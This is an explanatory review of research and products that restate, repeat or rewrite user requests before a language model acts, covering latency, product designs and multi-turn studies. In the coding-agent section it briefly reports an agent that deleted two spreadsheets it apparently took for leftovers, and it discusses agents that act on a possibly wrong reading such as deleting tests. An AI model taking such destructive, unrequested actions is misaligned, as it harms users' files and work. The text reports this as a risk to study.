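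With RE2, the user supplies the second copy of the question. In *EchoPrompt* (2023), Mekala, Razeghi and Singh had the model write it, replacing the usual "Let's think step by step" with instructions such as "Let's repeat the question and also think step by step." In their main example, Kelly has coins worth 145 cents and buys a drink for 55. With the usual instruction, the model added up the coins and answered 145. When it repeated the question first, it also subtracted the price of the drink and answered 90. On GSM8K, this approach raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy from 75.1% to 82.6%.

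EchoPrompt was itself sensitive to wording. With code-davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, an instruction to "repeat" the question lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 49.3% to 44.6%, while an otherwise identical instruction to "reiterate" it raised accuracy to 51.1%. Mekala and colleagues also let models write several rephrasings and found that accuracy dropped slightly as the models wrote more of them, so the gains did not come simply from producing more text.

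### Restating inside reasoning traces

Leviathan and colleagues expected repetition to do little for models that reason, because reasoning often already starts by repeating parts of the prompt. They mention this repetition as an observation and don't measure it, but others have looked at *reasoning traces*, the text that reasoning models write before their answers.

Reasoning models often restate the question, but the restatement takes up little of a long trace. Hao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes as Anchors*, trained a small classifier to detect whether a trace begins by restating the question. It detected a restatement in 71% to 86% of traces on GSM8K, depending on which of three open reasoning models wrote them. Two studies that sort the sentences of reasoning traces by function also treat restating as a separate category. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*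 (2025) describes sentences that paraphrase the task, often beginning with words like "Okay, so I need to figure out". In *Thought Anchors* (2025), sentences that parse or rephrase the problem make up 2.4% of traces on mathematical problems and usually come at the start.

There is some evidence that looking back at the question helps. Hao and colleagues took reasoning traces that had led to wrong answers, cut them off halfway and let the model continue, either directly or after inserting "now I need to look back at the question again:". The insertion raised the share of correct answers from 15.85% to 26.22% in a small DeepSeek reasoning model and from 21.34% to 29.27% in Qwen3-8B. It made no difference in a version of Qwen3-8B without reasoning training. Because the comparison condition had no inserted text, any phrase that makes the model stop and reconsider might have produced part of the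 gain.

Unlike a pasted copy, these restatements are usually in the model's own words. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, examined 400 traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and found that it typically begins by reformulating the problem. In one example, a robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and "half that much" white fibre. R1 first copied out the question, then interpreted "half that much" as half the blue. Later, it reread the question and considered whether the phrase could mean half of the total, but rejected this because of the sentence structure.

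R1 identified a possible ambiguity here and chose between the readings, which a pasted copy of the prompt can't do. But a model can also choose a wrong reading in its trace and build on it. Marjanović and colleagues found that R1 often returned to interpretations it had already examined, which took up space it could have used to explore others. Hao and colleagues measured how much an opening restatement raised the probability of the reasoning that followed. The increase was larger in traces that ended in wrong answers (1.29 against 1.14 in log-probability per token), and they suggest that a restatement may act as a kind of confirmation bias. The difference is small, and they didn't check whether the restatements themselves were wrong, so this is only weak evidence that restating a request locks a model into one reading.

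Models can also copy too much when the prompt is long. *Copy Less, Ground More* (Fang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven reasoning models on arithmetic problems hidden in large amounts of irrelevant text. All seven copied more as the prompt grew. On prompts of 64,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V3.2 got 55% to 64% of the problems right when it copied relatively little. Accuracy fell to 11% and then to zero in the traces with the most copying, which were nearly three times as long. Correct traces copied more of the relevant text and less of the irrelevant text. This is a correlation, and a model may copy more because it is already failing to solve the problem, although the same pattern appeared among problems that needed similar numbers of steps.

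### Prefill, decoding and latency

A model produces a response in two stages. In *prefill*, it processes the whole input, and it can work on all the input tokens in parallel. In *decoding*, it writes the output one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before. An extra input token therefore usually costs far less time than an extra output token. A rough formula for latency is

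T = c + i / a + o / b

where c is the fixed delay of calling the model, i and o are the numbers of input and output tokens, and a and b are the speeds of prefill and decoding in tokens per second.

The numbers in this example are invented but plausible. A request has 200 tokens and its answer has 300. Prefill runs at 5,000 tokens a second and decoding at 50, and each call has a fixed delay of 0.3 seconds. The plain request takes 0.3 + 0.04 + 6 = 6.34 seconds. The table shows how much time each method adds if a restatement has 120 tokens.

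| Method | Extra work per request | Added time (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the prompt | 200 input tokens | 0.04 seconds |
| Restating and answering in one response | 120 output tokens | 2.4 seconds |
| Restating in a separate call | 120 output tokens and a second call | about 2.8 seconds |
| Consistency-trained model | None | None |

The restatement takes 2.4 seconds because the model generates 120 tokens at 50 tokens a second. This lengthens the wait by about 38% here, but it would account for most of the wait if the answer were a single word. In the two-step version of Rephrase and Respond, the second call adds another 0.3 seconds of fixed delay and a little prefill.

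Real restatements vary in length. Yu and colleagues counted 80 to 97 extra tokens for the one-prompt version of Rephrase and Respond, which would take 1.6 to 1.9 seconds at the same speed. For one small reasoning model, Hao and colleagues put the average opening restatement at about 219 tokens, or 4.4 seconds. That average seems to include traces in which the classifier found no restatement, so the actual restatements may be longer. But when Hao and colleagues prepared some training examples both with and without a short restatement, the two versions differed by only 39 tokens on average.

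The long traces that Fang and colleagues observed take far longer to generate. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote about 21,000 tokens when it copied little and over 58,000 when it copied most. At 50 tokens a second, the extra tokens take more than 12 minutes.

Measurements of repetition agree with the arithmetic. Leviathan and colleagues found no increase in output length or latency, except that Anthropic's models took longer on very long requests, probably because of prefill. They measured through public interfaces, where network delays and other users' traffic also affect the times, and they advise some caution about the figures. Xu and colleagues timed RE2 on their own hardware with a small Llama-2 model and saw only a marginal increase. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with images, responses took two to five seconds, and repetition changed the time by at most 0.16 seconds in either direction across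 three model families. Seven of the nine models wrote shorter answers after repetition, which may have offset the extra prefill.

Repetition loses this advantage as prompts get longer. At the invented speeds above, a second copy of a 100,000-token prompt would add 20 seconds, and the two copies together might exceed the model's input limit. Repetition also doubles the input tokens, which costs money if the provider charges for them.

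Consistency training takes most of its time upfront, so it becomes more attractive the more requests a model handles. Adding 2.4 seconds to each of a million requests amounts to about 28 days of waiting. But the training saves this time only if it works on ordinary prompts. Zhang and colleagues trained one model on repeated images and questions and another on single ones. Training with repetition took 32.0 hours instead of 14.2, and the resulting model scored better only when the test prompts were also repeated. On single prompts, the two models scored 49.00 and 49.01 points, so users would still have to repeat every prompt to get the benefit.

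How much the delay matters depends on the task. In a tool that completes code as the programmer types, a 2.4-second delay would be too long. An agent that reorganises a tests folder may work for several minutes, so a restatement would hardly lengthen the job. If the agent waits for the programmer to approve the restatement, most of the delay comes from the programmer reading it.

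## Products that rewrite the user's request before acting on it

In several commercial products, a model rewrites the user's request before the main work starts. Some pass on both the original request and the rewrite, while others pass on only the rewrite. They also differ in whether users see the rewrite and whether they can correct it before the system has spent time or changed anything.

### Search queries in Cloudflare's AI Search

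AI Search, from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, answers questions using a customer's own documents. It first finds passages related to the question (*retrieval*), and a language model then writes an answer from them. Developers can switch on query rewriting, in which a model turns the question into search terms. In an example from Cloudflare's *System prompt*, a question about fixing a flat bike tyre becomes a string of terms that includes "puncture", "patch", "inflate" and "inner tube replacement".

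AI Search uses the rewritten query only for retrieval. The answering model receives the user's original question and the retrieved passages. If r is the rewritten query and D(r) stands for the passages it finds, then

p(y | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) · p(y | x, D(r))

The restatement can affect the answer only through the passages. If it misstates the question, the passages may be irrelevant, but the answering model can still compare them with what the user asked. Cloudflare's sample instructions tell the model to say when the documents don't contain enough information. A bad rewrite should therefore produce an unhelpful answer more often than a confident answer to a different question, though nothing guarantees this.

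Search also suits rewriting because a query can cover more than one reading of a request. The example query covers both patching a tyre and replacing its inner tube, which are different repairs. An agent asked to tidy up a tests folder, however, has to either delete or keep each file.

Developers can read the rewritten queries in Cloudflare's logs. Cloudflare doesn't describe any step where the person asking the question sees or approves the rewrite.

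### Questions and plans in deep research

Deep research is a ChatGPT feature that searches many sources and writes a report. This can take tens of minutes, which would be wasted if the model misread the request. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Deep research*, an intermediate model such as GPT-4.1 first asks the user about preferences, goals or constraints. It then combines the request and the user's replies into a more detailed prompt for the research model. The replies add new information about what the user meant, which a restatement alone does not.

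Developers who use the research models directly get neither step, so the model starts researching whatever it receives. OpenAI provides sample instructions for developers who want to add the steps themselves. These tell the rewriting model to include every detail the user gave and not to invent any. If the user left out something essential, the rewriting model should tell the research model to "treat it as flexible or accept all possible options". That is a sensible default for a report on surfboards, where an unstated budget only makes the comparison broader, but it would be a bad one for tidying a tests folder, because the possible options include deleting the files.

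The sample instructions also call for the new prompt to be in the first person, as if the user had written it. If the rewriting model adds a mistaken detail, nothing in the prompt shows the research model that the detail didn't come from the user.

ChatGPT also shows the user a proposed research plan. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the user can edit this plan before the research begins and interrupt later to change the focus. MacRumors (2026) reported the editable plan in February 2026. AWS's *Review and finalize research plan* describes a similar step in Amazon's Quick Research, where the user reads suggestions for improving the plan and types any changes into a box before the work starts.

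Unlike a restatement, a plan may list what the model will look up without showing how it understood the request. For example, a plan to compare surfboards by length and price might not show that the model has assumed the user is a beginner.

### Restated goals in coding agents

A sample prompt in OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* tells an agent to rephrase the user's goal before calling any tools, then outline a plan and describe each step as it works. The agent keeps the original request in its input, as in the one-prompt version of Rephrase and Respond. OpenAI recommends these messages because they help users follow a long task, but doesn't claim they make the model read requests more accurately.

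The user sees the restated goal, but the agent doesn't wait for a reply. In OpenAI's example, the agent says it will check the weather in San Francisco and give the temperature in both Fahrenheit and Celsius, then immediately calls the tool. A user who notices a misreading has to interrupt before the agent acts on it.

Another sample prompt in the guide tells the agent not to ask the user to confirm assumptions, "as you can always adjust later". An agent can't restore deleted files that have no backup. Elsewhere, though, OpenAI recommends that an agent be much more willing to ask before using a tool that deletes files than before running a search.

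Cursor is a code editor whose developers tested GPT-5 before its release. They prompted the model to almost never ask whether to proceed with a plan, since Cursor displays code edits as proposals that the user can reject. The user therefore corrects the proposed edits instead of a restatement of the request. This takes longer when the agent has misread the request, but the edits show exactly what would change, which a one-sentence restatement may not.

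OpenAI's later advice is to restate less. Its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends a short message that acknowledges the request and gives the first step, which it says makes the model seem more responsive. "I'll start by listing the files in the tests folder" would follow this advice, but it fits both readings of "tidy up". In separate guidance, OpenAI tells agents to proceed on their own unless a step is clearly destructive or irreversible. That exception helps only if the agent recognises such a step. The agent that deleted two spreadsheets in the experiments by Jones and colleagues seems to have treated them as leftovers, so it might not have stopped to ask.

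### Revised prompts in image tools

When a user asks for a picture through OpenAI's image generation tool, the chat model automatically revises the prompt before a separate model draws the image. In an example from OpenAI's *Image generation*, the user asks for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter and adds that both animals are cute and friendly and that the style is heartwarming.

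The original wording is unclear about which animal has the scarf. The revised prompt specifies the animal and adds a mood the user didn't mention. The software returns the revised prompt with the finished image, so a developer can find out afterwards why the cat has no scarf. The user can then ask for a change, which requires generating another image but does no lasting harm.

Rewriting can also add variation. Microsoft warns that the rewriting step it applies to prompts for DALL-E 3, an older OpenAI image model, doesn't always produce the same text, so one prompt may lead to many different images. Customers can't switch the step off. This variation may be welcome in images, but an agent that restated identical requests differently could also act on them differently.

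| Product | What the next step works from | What the user sees | Correction before work starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's AI Search | The original question and passages found with the rewritten query | No restatement, though developers can read the logs | No |
| Deep research in ChatGPT | An expanded prompt | Clarifying questions and a plan | Yes |
| Agent using the GPT-5 sample prompt | The original request and the restated goal | The restated goal | Only by interrupting |
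| OpenAI's image tool | A revised prompt | The image, and the revised prompt if the application shows it | No |

Of the four products, only deep research lets the user make corrections before it starts. This makes sense because the research takes a long time, but deep research also can't do much damage, because OpenAI notes that it only reads from connected apps without changing anything in them. A coding agent can change or delete files, yet the sample prompts encourage it to carry on. A confirmation step would be more useful there, at least before deletions.

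### A test on real users' requests

The documentation for these products doesn't report how often a rewrite changes what the user meant. Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational User-AI Intervention*, tested this on requests from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. They chose requests that had led to a response the user seemed dissatisfied with. The five categories they studied, mostly software questions, contain nearly 5,000 conversations.

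A rewriting model, instructed to preserve the user's intent, received the request and the conversation up to that point. It decided whether the request needed changing, listed any assumptions it had to make, and wrote a new version. A chatbot answered the new version, and GPT-4o compared this answer with the one in the original conversation.

| Rewriting model | Answering model | New answer preferred |
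|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 79.6% |
| Ministral-3B | GPT-4o | 66.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o | 58.9% |
| Ministral-3B | Ministral-3B | 42.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B | 36.5% |

The top figure probably overstates the benefit of rewriting. The original answers had left users dissatisfied, so a second attempt would often look better even if the request weren't reworded. The answering model also changed, and the comparison doesn't include GPT-4o's answers to the original requests. Switching the answering model from Llama-3-8B to GPT-4o while keeping the same rewriting model raised the share by 22 points.

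The three rows where GPT-4o answered are more informative. The share of preferred answers ranged from 58.9% to 79.6% depending on which model rewrote the request, so the quality of the restatement seems to matter. Deng and colleagues saw the same effect when GPT-4 reworded questions for Vicuna.

#### Whether the rewrites kept the user's intent

Sarkar and colleagues checked a sample of 100 conversations by hand. Five of the researchers acted as judges, with at least two for each conversation. They compared each rewritten request with the original and rated on a three-point scale how well it kept the user's intent. On average, 74% of the rewrites kept it strongly, 21% kept it "somewhat" and 5% scored lower.

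A product that rewrote every request with a 5% failure rate would change the meaning of one request in twenty. The 5% figure is only a rough guide, because the sample is small and these requests had already gone badly. The judges were also assessing their own method, and they could only infer what the users had meant.

Most of the low scores came from writing requests that were explicit or otherwise inappropriate. The rewriting model made these more acceptable, often changing them completely. For software requests, rewrites tended to score low when they tried to make the request more specific or spell out its goal. Rewrites that kept the intent mostly tidied the structure or shortened the text. Adding information therefore seems riskier than rearranging it, although requests are often unclear because they lack information.

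The judges found assumptions in 74 of the 100 rewrites and considered about two thirds of these very plausible. One unsuccessful rewrite relied on the assumption that the user had Excel 2016. A plausible assumption can still be wrong for a particular user, and plausibility showed no clear relation to whether the new answer was better.

Rewriting worked better with more context. When GPT-4o both rewrote the requests and answered them, the new answers won the automatic comparison in 78.3% of conversations with fewer than five turns and 83.0% of longer ones. For the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 68.2% and 81.2%. Sarkar and colleagues recommend that a model ask a question early in a conversation instead of guessing.

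The rewriting model sometimes did the task itself instead of rewriting the request. For example, when given a request that began with "modify:", it modified the text.

### Short intents as keys to stored plans

An agent that handles the same kinds of request every day can save time and money by storing its plans. Once it has worked out which tools to use for "Check email from Alice", it can reuse the plan for "Check email from Bob". *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (Basu, 2026) proposes reducing each request to an action and a target, such as "retrieve email" and "email". The system stores the plan with this pair as its *key*. Software extracts details such as Alice's name separately and inserts them when the plan runs.

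The key is a very short restatement of the request, and the system uses only the key to choose which stored plan to run. Suppose it has one plan for reorganising files and another for deleting them. If it gives "tidy up the tests folder" the key for deletion, it fetches the deletion plan, inserts the folder's name and runs it. The deletion plan may be good for the request it was made for, but no model reads the words "tidy up" again, so no later step can catch the mistake.

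Such errors are likely when requests look similar. An older approach compares *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and reuses a stored result when the embeddings of two requests are close enough. In Basu's example, "check email" and "send email" have a similarity of 0.91 although they need different tools, while two ways of asking for a share price have a similarity of only about 0.65. Another method, which replaces names with placeholders and compares the templates, found a stored plan for 69.3% of requests, but only 48.1% of those plans were right.

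#### Consistent keys and safe keys

Basu argues that a key doesn't have to be an accurate description. If every request to check email gets the key "weather", the system still finds the right plan, as long as no weather request gets the same key. This differs from a locked-in reading, because the plan stored under the wrong key still does what the user wanted.

Two measures separate the possible failures:

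h = 1 − H(Intent | Key) / H(Intent)

c = 1 − H(Key | Intent) / H(Key)

H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. H(Intent | Key) is how uncertain we still are about what the user wants once we know the key. If each key belongs to only one intent, no uncertainty remains and h is 1. The consistency score c is 1 when all requests with the same intent share a key.

A system might receive five requests to check email and five to send it. If all ten get the same key, consistency (c) is perfect but h is 0, and whichever plan the system stores is wrong for half the requests. If every request gets its own key, h is 1 but c falls to 0.30, and the system never reuses a plan. A developer therefore needs to maximise c while keeping h high enough for safety.

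Basu assigned the keys with SetFit, a method for training a small text classifier from a few examples. With eight examples per key, the classifier was right 91.1% of the time on MASSIVE, an Amazon dataset of requests that Basu sorted into eight classes. It was right only 55.3% of the time on NyayaBench v2, Basu's own collection of requests to voice assistants, smart home devices and other agents, which had 20 classes. At that accuracy, a system that reused a plan for every request would often run the wrong one.

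The system can avoid some of these errors by using a stored plan only when the classifier is confident and sending other requests to a language model. On MASSIVE, at one confidence threshold, it used stored plans for 88.0% of requests, and 4.6% of those were wrong. On a test sample of 280 NyayaBench requests, the threshold that removed all errors let it use stored plans for only nine. Basu projects a cost of $0.80 a month for 50 requests a day, compared with $31.72 when a large model handles everything, but this projection is based on assumed traffic. Basu didn't run the plans on a live agent, so we don't know how much damage the wrong ones would do.

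#### Training the classifier for consistency

Because consistent keys matter here, Basu also tried to train for them directly. For each training example, he made three variants by swapping, deleting or repeating words. He then added a *consistency loss* to the training objective, which penalised the classifier when it gave an example and its variant different keys.

| Test set | Measure | Ordinary training | With consistency loss |
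|---|---|---|---|
| MASSIVE | Accuracy | 91.56% | 90.92% |
| MASSIVE | Consistency | 89.4% | 89.0% |
| MASSIVE | Training time | 4.5 seconds | 15.5 seconds |
| NyayaBench v2 | Accuracy | 21.6% | 21.7% |
| NyayaBench v2 | Consistency | 66.5% | 58.8% |
| NyayaBench v2 | Training time | 10.0 seconds | 39.0 seconds |

On MASSIVE, training took 3.4 times as long and brought no benefit. The small drops in accuracy and consistency were within the variation between training runs. On NyayaBench, consistency fell by 7.7 points, but this result isn't a good basis for judging the method because accuracy was about 22% with either kind of training, far below the 55.3% in the main experiment.

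Basu suggests that the extra loss adds little because SetFit's ordinary training already pulls examples with the same label together and pushes others apart. The variants may also have done harm, because deleting a word can change what a request asks for. If "send email to Alice" loses its verb, for example, a consistency loss still trains the classifier to treat the two versions as the same.

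## An experiment on models that settle on a wrong reading early

People often begin a conversation with a rough request and add the details later. A model that answers the first message has to guess the rest, and it should drop its guesses when the details arrive. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how well models handle this by giving 15 of them the same requests either all at once or in pieces over several turns (a turn is one message from the user and the model's reply). Scores were 39% lower on average when the requests came in pieces.

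The researchers' main explanation is that models guess early and then rely on their guesses. If so, a model can get stuck on a wrong reading even when nobody asks it to restate the request.

### Splitting requests into pieces

The researchers started with 600 complete instructions and split each one across several messages. In one complete instruction, the user asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the target, the hourly rate and the melting rate in later messages. GPT-4o proposed the splits, and the researchers checked and edited them.

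A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It had all the pieces, revealed at most one per turn and rephrased each one. The tested model wasn't told that more details were coming, and could ask a question, discuss the problem or attempt an answer. The conversation ended when an attempt was correct or the pieces ran out. Only the best attempt counted. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) note in a revised version of the paper that this scoring favours the conversations, because a model that gets the complete instruction has only one attempt.

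The 15 models ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was among the strongest at the time. The table gives Gemini's average scores out of 100.

| Task | Complete instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a Python function | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Write a database query | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Write calls to software tools | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
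| Solve an arithmetic problem | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Describe a table in a sentence | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Summarise documents with citations | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

The middle column shows whether splitting the instruction was itself responsible for the lower scores, for example because information was lost. Across all models, listing the pieces in a single message gave 95.1% of the score achieved with the complete instruction. Three of the smaller models lost more, between 8% and 14%, which Laban and colleagues attribute to their sensitivity to rewording. But spreading the pieces over several turns lowered even these models' scores far more than rewording did.

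### Ability and reliability

Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times per model and computed two measures from the ten scores:

aptitude = 90th percentile

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude is how well a model does in its best runs, and unreliability is the gap between its good and bad runs. Suppose a model's average on ten tasks falls to 60%. It might always solve six tasks and never solve the other four, which would be a loss of aptitude. Or it might solve nine tasks in six or seven runs out of ten, which would mostly be a loss of reliability.

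The results looked more like the second case. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. For the same instruction, scores in good and bad conversations differed by about 50 points.

These measures can hide a large loss of ability, though. On a pass-or-fail task, two successes in ten runs are enough for an aptitude of 100. A model that always solved a task from the complete instruction, but solved it in only two of ten conversations, would therefore show no loss of aptitude. We can conclude from the figures that models could still solve most of the tasks sometimes, but not how often.

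The ten conversations also differed because the simulated user varied its wording and the order of the details. In a test on 40 instructions, Laban and colleagues reduced random sampling to a minimum for both the simulated user and GPT-4o. Unreliability fell from 41.0 to 29.7 points, but it was only 2.8 points for complete instructions under the same setting. Small differences early in a conversation seem to grow as it continues.

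### Early guesses that stay in the conversation

In one conversation that Laban and colleagues print, the user asks Llama-3.1-8B for the total calories in Andrew's pastries without saying what he baked. The model made up four kinds, including chocolate croissants, and estimated their calories. When the user mentioned 200 mini cinnamon rolls, the model added them as a fifth kind. Two turns later it was still adjusting the croissants. Its last answer was 45,000 calories, which covers only the blueberry muffins, while the correct total was 85,000. The invented pastries were no longer part of the calculation by then, though they may have confused the model.

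The timing of answers fits the same explanation. In the programming and arithmetic tasks, models averaged 30.9 when they first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. This comparison wasn't possible on the other four tasks because models usually answered immediately. Part of the gap may exist because a correct answer ends the conversation, so a first attempt that succeeds is always in the last turn.

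Answers also tended to get longer with each attempt. Even the correct programs were 27% longer when they came from a conversation, perhaps because they still contained code written for an earlier guess. Models may also have missed details that the user gave midway. In the summary task, they cited documents from the middle turns less often than documents from the first and last turns.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of the model's own replies more directly in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. They took nearly 3,000 finished conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and replaced the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". They kept the user's messages the same and had the model write a new final answer. The average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model's old guesses had caused most of the loss, removing them should have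 recovered most of it. The small gain may understate the harm from those guesses, because the replacement also removed useful text, such as the question a user was answering with "yes".

Individual conversations sometimes changed a lot more. Li and colleagues picked 237 conversations that had gone clearly worse than the single-message version and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. Some would have improved by luck, because all of these conversations had gone badly and each got about six replacements. Early replies probably harm the results of some conversations but don't explain most of the average loss.

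### Repeating the user's words

Laban and colleagues tried two ways of restating the request. *Recap* adds a final message that lists everything the user has said and asks for another attempt. *Snowball* repeats all the user's earlier messages at every turn before adding the new one. The researchers tested both on the first four tasks in the table above.

| Version | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
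| Complete instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, with Snowball | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, with Recap | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Recap recovered 44% of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and 52% for GPT-4o. Snowball recovered 31% for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o. The paper's stated range for Snowball is 15–20%, which matches only the GPT-4o result. Telling GPT-4o in advance that the user might leave things out, and that it could ask questions, raised its average by about one point.

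Recap has advantages that a real system wouldn't have. Its final message tells the model that its earlier answers were wrong, and since only the best attempt counts, an extra attempt can't lower the score. In real use, there's also no way to know which message will be the user's last. Snowball avoids these problems and, like repeating a single prompt, adds little delay unless the conversation is very long.

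The Recap result is also some of the best evidence that the earlier conversation lowers a model's performance. GPT-4o solved 90.9% of the tasks when it received the list of pieces in a fresh conversation, but only 76.6% when it received nearly the same list at the end of a longer conversation. In both cases, the last message contained all the information.

Both methods repeat the user's own messages, while a restatement by the model can include its misunderstandings. Suppose the programmer asks an agent to tidy up the tests folder, and the agent replies that it will remove the unused tests. The programmer then adds "group them by feature" and "keep the payment tests". A list of the programmer's messages contains nothing about deletion. But if the agent sums up the conversation itself, it might write "Delete the unused tests except the payment tests, and group the rest by feature", which makes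 its guess about deletion look like part of the request.

Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then paste the result into a new conversation. Their results support starting again with the pieces of the request as the user gave them. But a summary written by the model could carry a wrong guess into the new conversation, although the user can read it first.

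### Newer models and rejected changes

The problem remains in models from 2026. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted 414 of the tasks and gave them to eight newer or smaller models. Average accuracy fell from 91.7% with a single message to 55.4% in conversation. They scored only the final response, so we can't directly compare this drop with the earlier one. The table shows accuracy with a single message, then in conversation.

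| Task | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.0% → 93.0% | 97.0% → 88.0% | 98.0% → 95.0% |
| Database queries | 94.4% → 43.0% | 94.4% → 42.1% | 92.5% → 36.4% |
| Calls to software tools | 86.5% → 41.3% | 95.2% → 51.0% | 94.2% → 37.5% |
| Arithmetic | 95.1% → 76.7% | 95.1% → 65.0% | 98.1% → 56.3% |

These models are much more robust at programming than earlier ones, but they still show large losses on the other tasks. The database results look odd because five of the eight models, which differ widely in ability, solved either 45 or 46 of the 107 tasks in conversation. That suggests a common cause in the test itself, such as split requests that leave something unclear.

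Not every model has this drop in performance. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) studied models that retrieve documents before answering, and at least one kept nearly all of its single-message performance. For some retrieval methods, consolidating the conversation eliminated the drop.

Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when a user suggests a change and then rejects it. In their example, the user is buying four bags, considers buying two, and decides to stay with four, so the correct total is still $300. Accuracy in such conversations was 47.4%, eight points lower than without the suggestion. When a model failed a task that it had solved without the suggestion, its answer contained the rejected change 59.6% of the time.

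Repeating everything the user has said would also repeat the rejected change. A model that writes its own restatement can leave that change out if it has understood the rejection. So repeating the user's exact words is safer when the model has guessed wrong, but the model's own restatement may be better when the user has changed their mind.

### A separate step that rewrites the conversation

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) puts a rewriting model, called a mediator, between the user and the answering model. The mediator reads the whole conversation and writes a single complete request in the user's voice. As in System 2 Attention, the answering model sees only the rewritten text. This removes the old guesses from its input, but also any detail the mediator left out.

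The mediator follows a short list of rules. To produce them, Liu and colleagues took five examples from each task and gave another model the failed conversations and the complete instructions. That model compared the two and wrote general advice, such as taking numbers only from the user and ignoring the assistant's replies.

| Answering model | Complete instruction | Conversation | With mediator | Share of loss recovered |
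|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 | 62% |

(The paper prints 92.7 for GPT-5.2 with complete instructions, but its four task scores average 91.1.)

The rules seem to matter a great deal. When Liu and colleagues used a plain summary of the conversation with GPT-4o-mini, the average rose only from 53.6 to 54.7, and the database score fell from 52.5 to 44.9, so a restatement can lower scores on at least one kind of task. The rules came from failures on the same set of tasks, with the same kind of simulated user, so they may work less well for real people.

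Liu and colleagues argue that better models can't solve the problem, because the user's messages leave out information about what the user wants. That is true early in a conversation, but by the end of these tests the user has supplied every piece, and models do well when the same pieces arrive in one message. The newer models' strong programming results are also evidence against the argument. The argument applies better to a request like "tidy up the tests folder" that the user never clarifies.

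The mediator also adds the delay of a separate call each time it runs. In *MT-OSC*, Singh, Tu and colleagues instead condense the chat history in the background.

Training can avoid the extra step. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trains models on their own behaviour with single messages. Chen and colleagues use a similar method, a form of consistency training in which a model given the whole conversation is trained to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy given the equivalent complete request. Their method raised average accuracy in conversation from 40.3% to 51.1% across four open models, but Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 37.9% to 23.3% on arithmetic problems with a rejected change.

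### Measuring faulty restatements

A small mistake in a restatement can rule out every correct answer. In an example from *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026), a user looking for a flight says "Not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records that the flight must leave before 6 p.m. Every flight it then suggests is wrong, however carefully it searches.

How much this matters depends on what share of restatements drop or alter a constraint, and how often the final answer follows the mistake. The studies by Laban, Liu and their colleagues report neither figure. In the study by Sarkar and colleagues, 5% of the hand-checked rewrites failed to keep the user's intent even somewhat, which gives a rough idea of the first figure. If answers followed such mistakes 80% of the time (an invented figure), about 4% of requests would go wrong in this way.

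An experiment could use pairs of tasks like those that Chen and colleagues wrote, in which changing one constraint changes the correct answer. With four bags the total is $300, and with two it is $150, so the answer reveals which number the model used. The model would first write a restatement, and the researchers would count the constraints it had dropped or altered. They would then have it answer the same request under four conditions:

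- with the conversation alone
- with the conversation and its own restatement
- with the conversation and a correct restatement
- with the conversation and a restatement in which four bags have become two

If the $150 answer is more common in the last condition than with the conversation alone, the faulty restatement caused the difference. Repeating the last two conditions without the conversation would show how much less often the model makes the mistake when it can see the original words.

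The results from Laban and colleagues can't replace this experiment because they suggest that early readings can persist, not that asking for a restatement makes them persist. The models in their tests offered complete answers on their own. Asking for a one-sentence restatement might put a wrong reading into the conversation, or it might prevent a premature answer that would have done more harm.

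Their simulated user also had instructions to give only minimal information and not to be proactive, and it rarely corrected the model. A programmer who reads "I'll delete the unused tests" can object before the agent deletes anything, just as users of deep research can object when they see its plan. The experiment would therefore need another condition in which real users can read and correct the restatement, and researchers count how many altered constraints those users notice.

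## Flip-Flop Consistency: training on the majority answer across wordings

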